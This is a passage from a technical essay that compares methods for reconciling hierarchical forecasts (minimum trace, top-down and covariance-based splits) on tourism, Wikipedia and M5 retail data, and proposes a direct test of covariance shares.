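Minimum trace improved the regional forecasts but made the national forecast 10% to 16% worse. A tourism ministry that cares about the national figure would want to keep that forecast fixed. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test a top-down split, but equal weighting, in the last row, is a rough substitute. Equal weighting amounts to assuming that a miss of a thousand nights is as likely for the whole country as for one region, so it barely changes the national forecast. It still gave the regional forecasts most of the improvement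 they got from minimum trace.

In the earlier tourism table, equal weights made forecasts of the base series 14% worse. That hierarchy has many tiny series, such as business trips to a remote region, and equal weights adjust them by as many nights as the large ones. The relative measure counts each tiny series as much as a large one, whereas tiny series barely affect an average of raw squared errors.

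The free regression with ridge shrinkage did better than every method in the table. With ARIMA forecasts, it lowered the national error by 6.3% and the regional errors by 14.1%. With exponential smoothing, it lowered the errors at both levels by about 7%.

Nguyen and colleagues' simulation, with two series and a hidden factor, is simple enough to work out how top-down splits would have performed. When each series was forecast from its own history, minimum trace lowered the summed squared error of the total and both parts from 8.600 to 8.569. The two series differ only by noise, so the total's history contains everything that helps to predict either one. The forecast of the total is therefore efficient, so minimum trace leaves it unchanged and, by symmetry, divides the discrepancy equally between the two series, which is exactly the covariance split. Giving each series half of the total would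 have done slightly better, at about 8.49, the same as the free regression, because the mix is constant and the starting forecasts add only noise to the split.

The other version of the experiment differs only in that the forecast of one component uses the hidden factor. This makes the sum of the components' starting forecasts much more accurate than the forecast of the total. Minimum trace adjusts the total and cuts the summed error from 7.776 to 4.343. The covariance split has to keep the less accurate total, and it raises the summed error to about 9.1.

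### What the covariances added

In Zhang and colleagues' simulation with ARIMA models and a fixed total, using shrinkage covariances instead of variances alone lowered the base-series error from 7.536 to 7.530 but raised the intermediate-series error from 12.150 to 12.173. With noisier base series, the base-series error fell from 8.613 to 8.598. The largest gain for the base series in any of these simulations was about 0.2%.

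The first simulation left little room for covariances to improve accuracy. Its four base series have separate trends and seasonal patterns, but all come from the same kind of model, with random shocks of equal variance, so every sensible method assigns each series close to a quarter of the discrepancy. Even equal weights reduced the error to 7.556. Covariances can help much only when some series' shares based on covariances differ a lot from their shares based on variances, as for a product whose sales are erratic for reasons that don't affect the other products.

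Zhang and colleagues also used a more varied dataset, the daily views of Wikipedia articles about social networks from June 2016 to June 2017, in 1,041 series. With exponential smoothing and the total held fixed, reconciliation raised the base-series error from 58.9 to 62.5 with variances alone and to 100.6 with shrinkage covariances. With ARIMA models below the total, the error rose from 55.0 to 56.3 and 56.7, respectively. The covariance estimates were probably poor, because there are more than twice as many series as days and web traffic has sudden spikes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fixing the total lets reconciliation use the covariances better. This holds against full reconciliation, which had a total error of 25,268 under the same covariances, compared with 12,210 for the fixed forecast. The base-series forecasts, however, were more accurate without the covariances.

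On tourism data, shrinkage covariances helped full reconciliation. They lowered the base-series score from 0.9955 to 0.9910 in Di Fonzo and Girolimetto's table and improved every column in Nguyen and colleagues' table. But these matrices also contain the errors of the aggregates, so part of the gain comes from adjusting the aggregates better, and a split that keeps the total unchanged can't benefit from that part.

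The evidence for covariances is stronger when a forecaster needs ranges as well as single figures. In 2024, Hollyman and colleagues scored whole forecast distributions on the same 525 tourism series. They used the log score, which penalises a forecast for giving a low probability to what then happened. They express it as a percentage of the score for bottom-up forecasts with zero covariances. Adding shrinkage covariances to those forecasts improved the national score to 94.9% for the first quarter ahead and 93.3% for the fourth. The single-figure forecasts did not change, so all of the improvement came from the covariances. The score for the base series got slightly worse, rising to about 101.5%.

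Minimum trace shows the same contrast. Using variances alone instead of shrinkage covariances raised the national root mean squared error only from 85.5% to 88.0% of the bottom-up figure in the first quarter. The same change raised the log score from 101.8 to 187.6. A forecaster who ignores covariances may still get a decent forecast of national travel, but will greatly underestimate its uncertainty.

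Hollyman and colleagues' own method uses the covariance split only to prepare inputs for a regression, and they never score the split alone. Before taking in any outside forecasts, their baseline model that adapts at a medium speed already had base-series errors of 92.6% of the bottom-up figure in the first quarter and 89.2% in the fourth. Adding the outside forecasts changed these to 92.4% and 89.7%, and made the national forecast slightly worse in the first quarter, raising its error from 80.5% to 81.6%. With a slower baseline, the outside forecasts cut the national error from 96.7% to 89.8%, so they were most useful where the baseline was weak.

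The regression weights give a little evidence about the split itself. For holiday travel to the north coast of New South Wales, the largest base series, the forecast split from the national total received a slightly negative weight on average because forecasts from other levels had made it redundant. This result covers only one series, and a company with no forecasts between the total and its products wouldn't have those alternatives.

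Hollyman and colleagues also tested the method on the M5 data, which has 30,490 base series of Walmart sales and 42,840 series in all. Over more than three years of test weeks, they forecast the next seven days each Sunday. Their forecast distributions scored 20% to 22% better than those from bottom-up exponential smoothing for single products in single stores, and 9% to 17% better for total sales. However, the bottom-up forecasts assumed zero covariances, and the comparison included neither minimum trace nor a simple top-down split. The result therefore supports the system as a whole but does not show which part of it produced the improvement.

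The single-figure results on M5 are harder to interpret. Hollyman and colleagues write that their combined forecasts improved on the base series by around 2%, but in their table the errors that match this claim are in the baseline model's row, and the combined forecasts are 8% worse one day ahead. The most likely explanation seems to be that the labels of the two rows were switched, which would make the table match the text. Even with the labels corrected, bottom-up forecasting is hard to beat for total sales on most days of the week.

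### How to test the split directly

A direct test would use the same starting forecasts and the same aggregate forecast, and change only the shares. At each date, the forecaster would compute covariance shares, variance shares and forecast shares from the errors known at the time, split the discrepancy using each set, and compare the errors of the resulting component forecasts. The Australian tourism data are public and would be adequate for a first attempt.

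Comparing the accuracy of the two splits takes a lot of data. In the running example with three products, the summed error variance is 18.0 for the covariance split and 18.3 for the variances-only split. Even with an exact total, normal errors and a known W, it would take about 220 months for that difference to reach twice its standard error, so three years of data from one product line isn't enough. A retailer with 100 similar product lines could collect enough data in under three months if their errors were independent of one another, and in somewhat longer if they weren't.

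An average over all series can also hide the effect on the series that matter most. If ignoring the covariances raised the squared error of the one erratic product among 1,000 by 50%, the geometric mean of the squared errors over all the products would rise by only 0.04%. The test should therefore include separate results for the series whose covariance shares and variance shares differ most.
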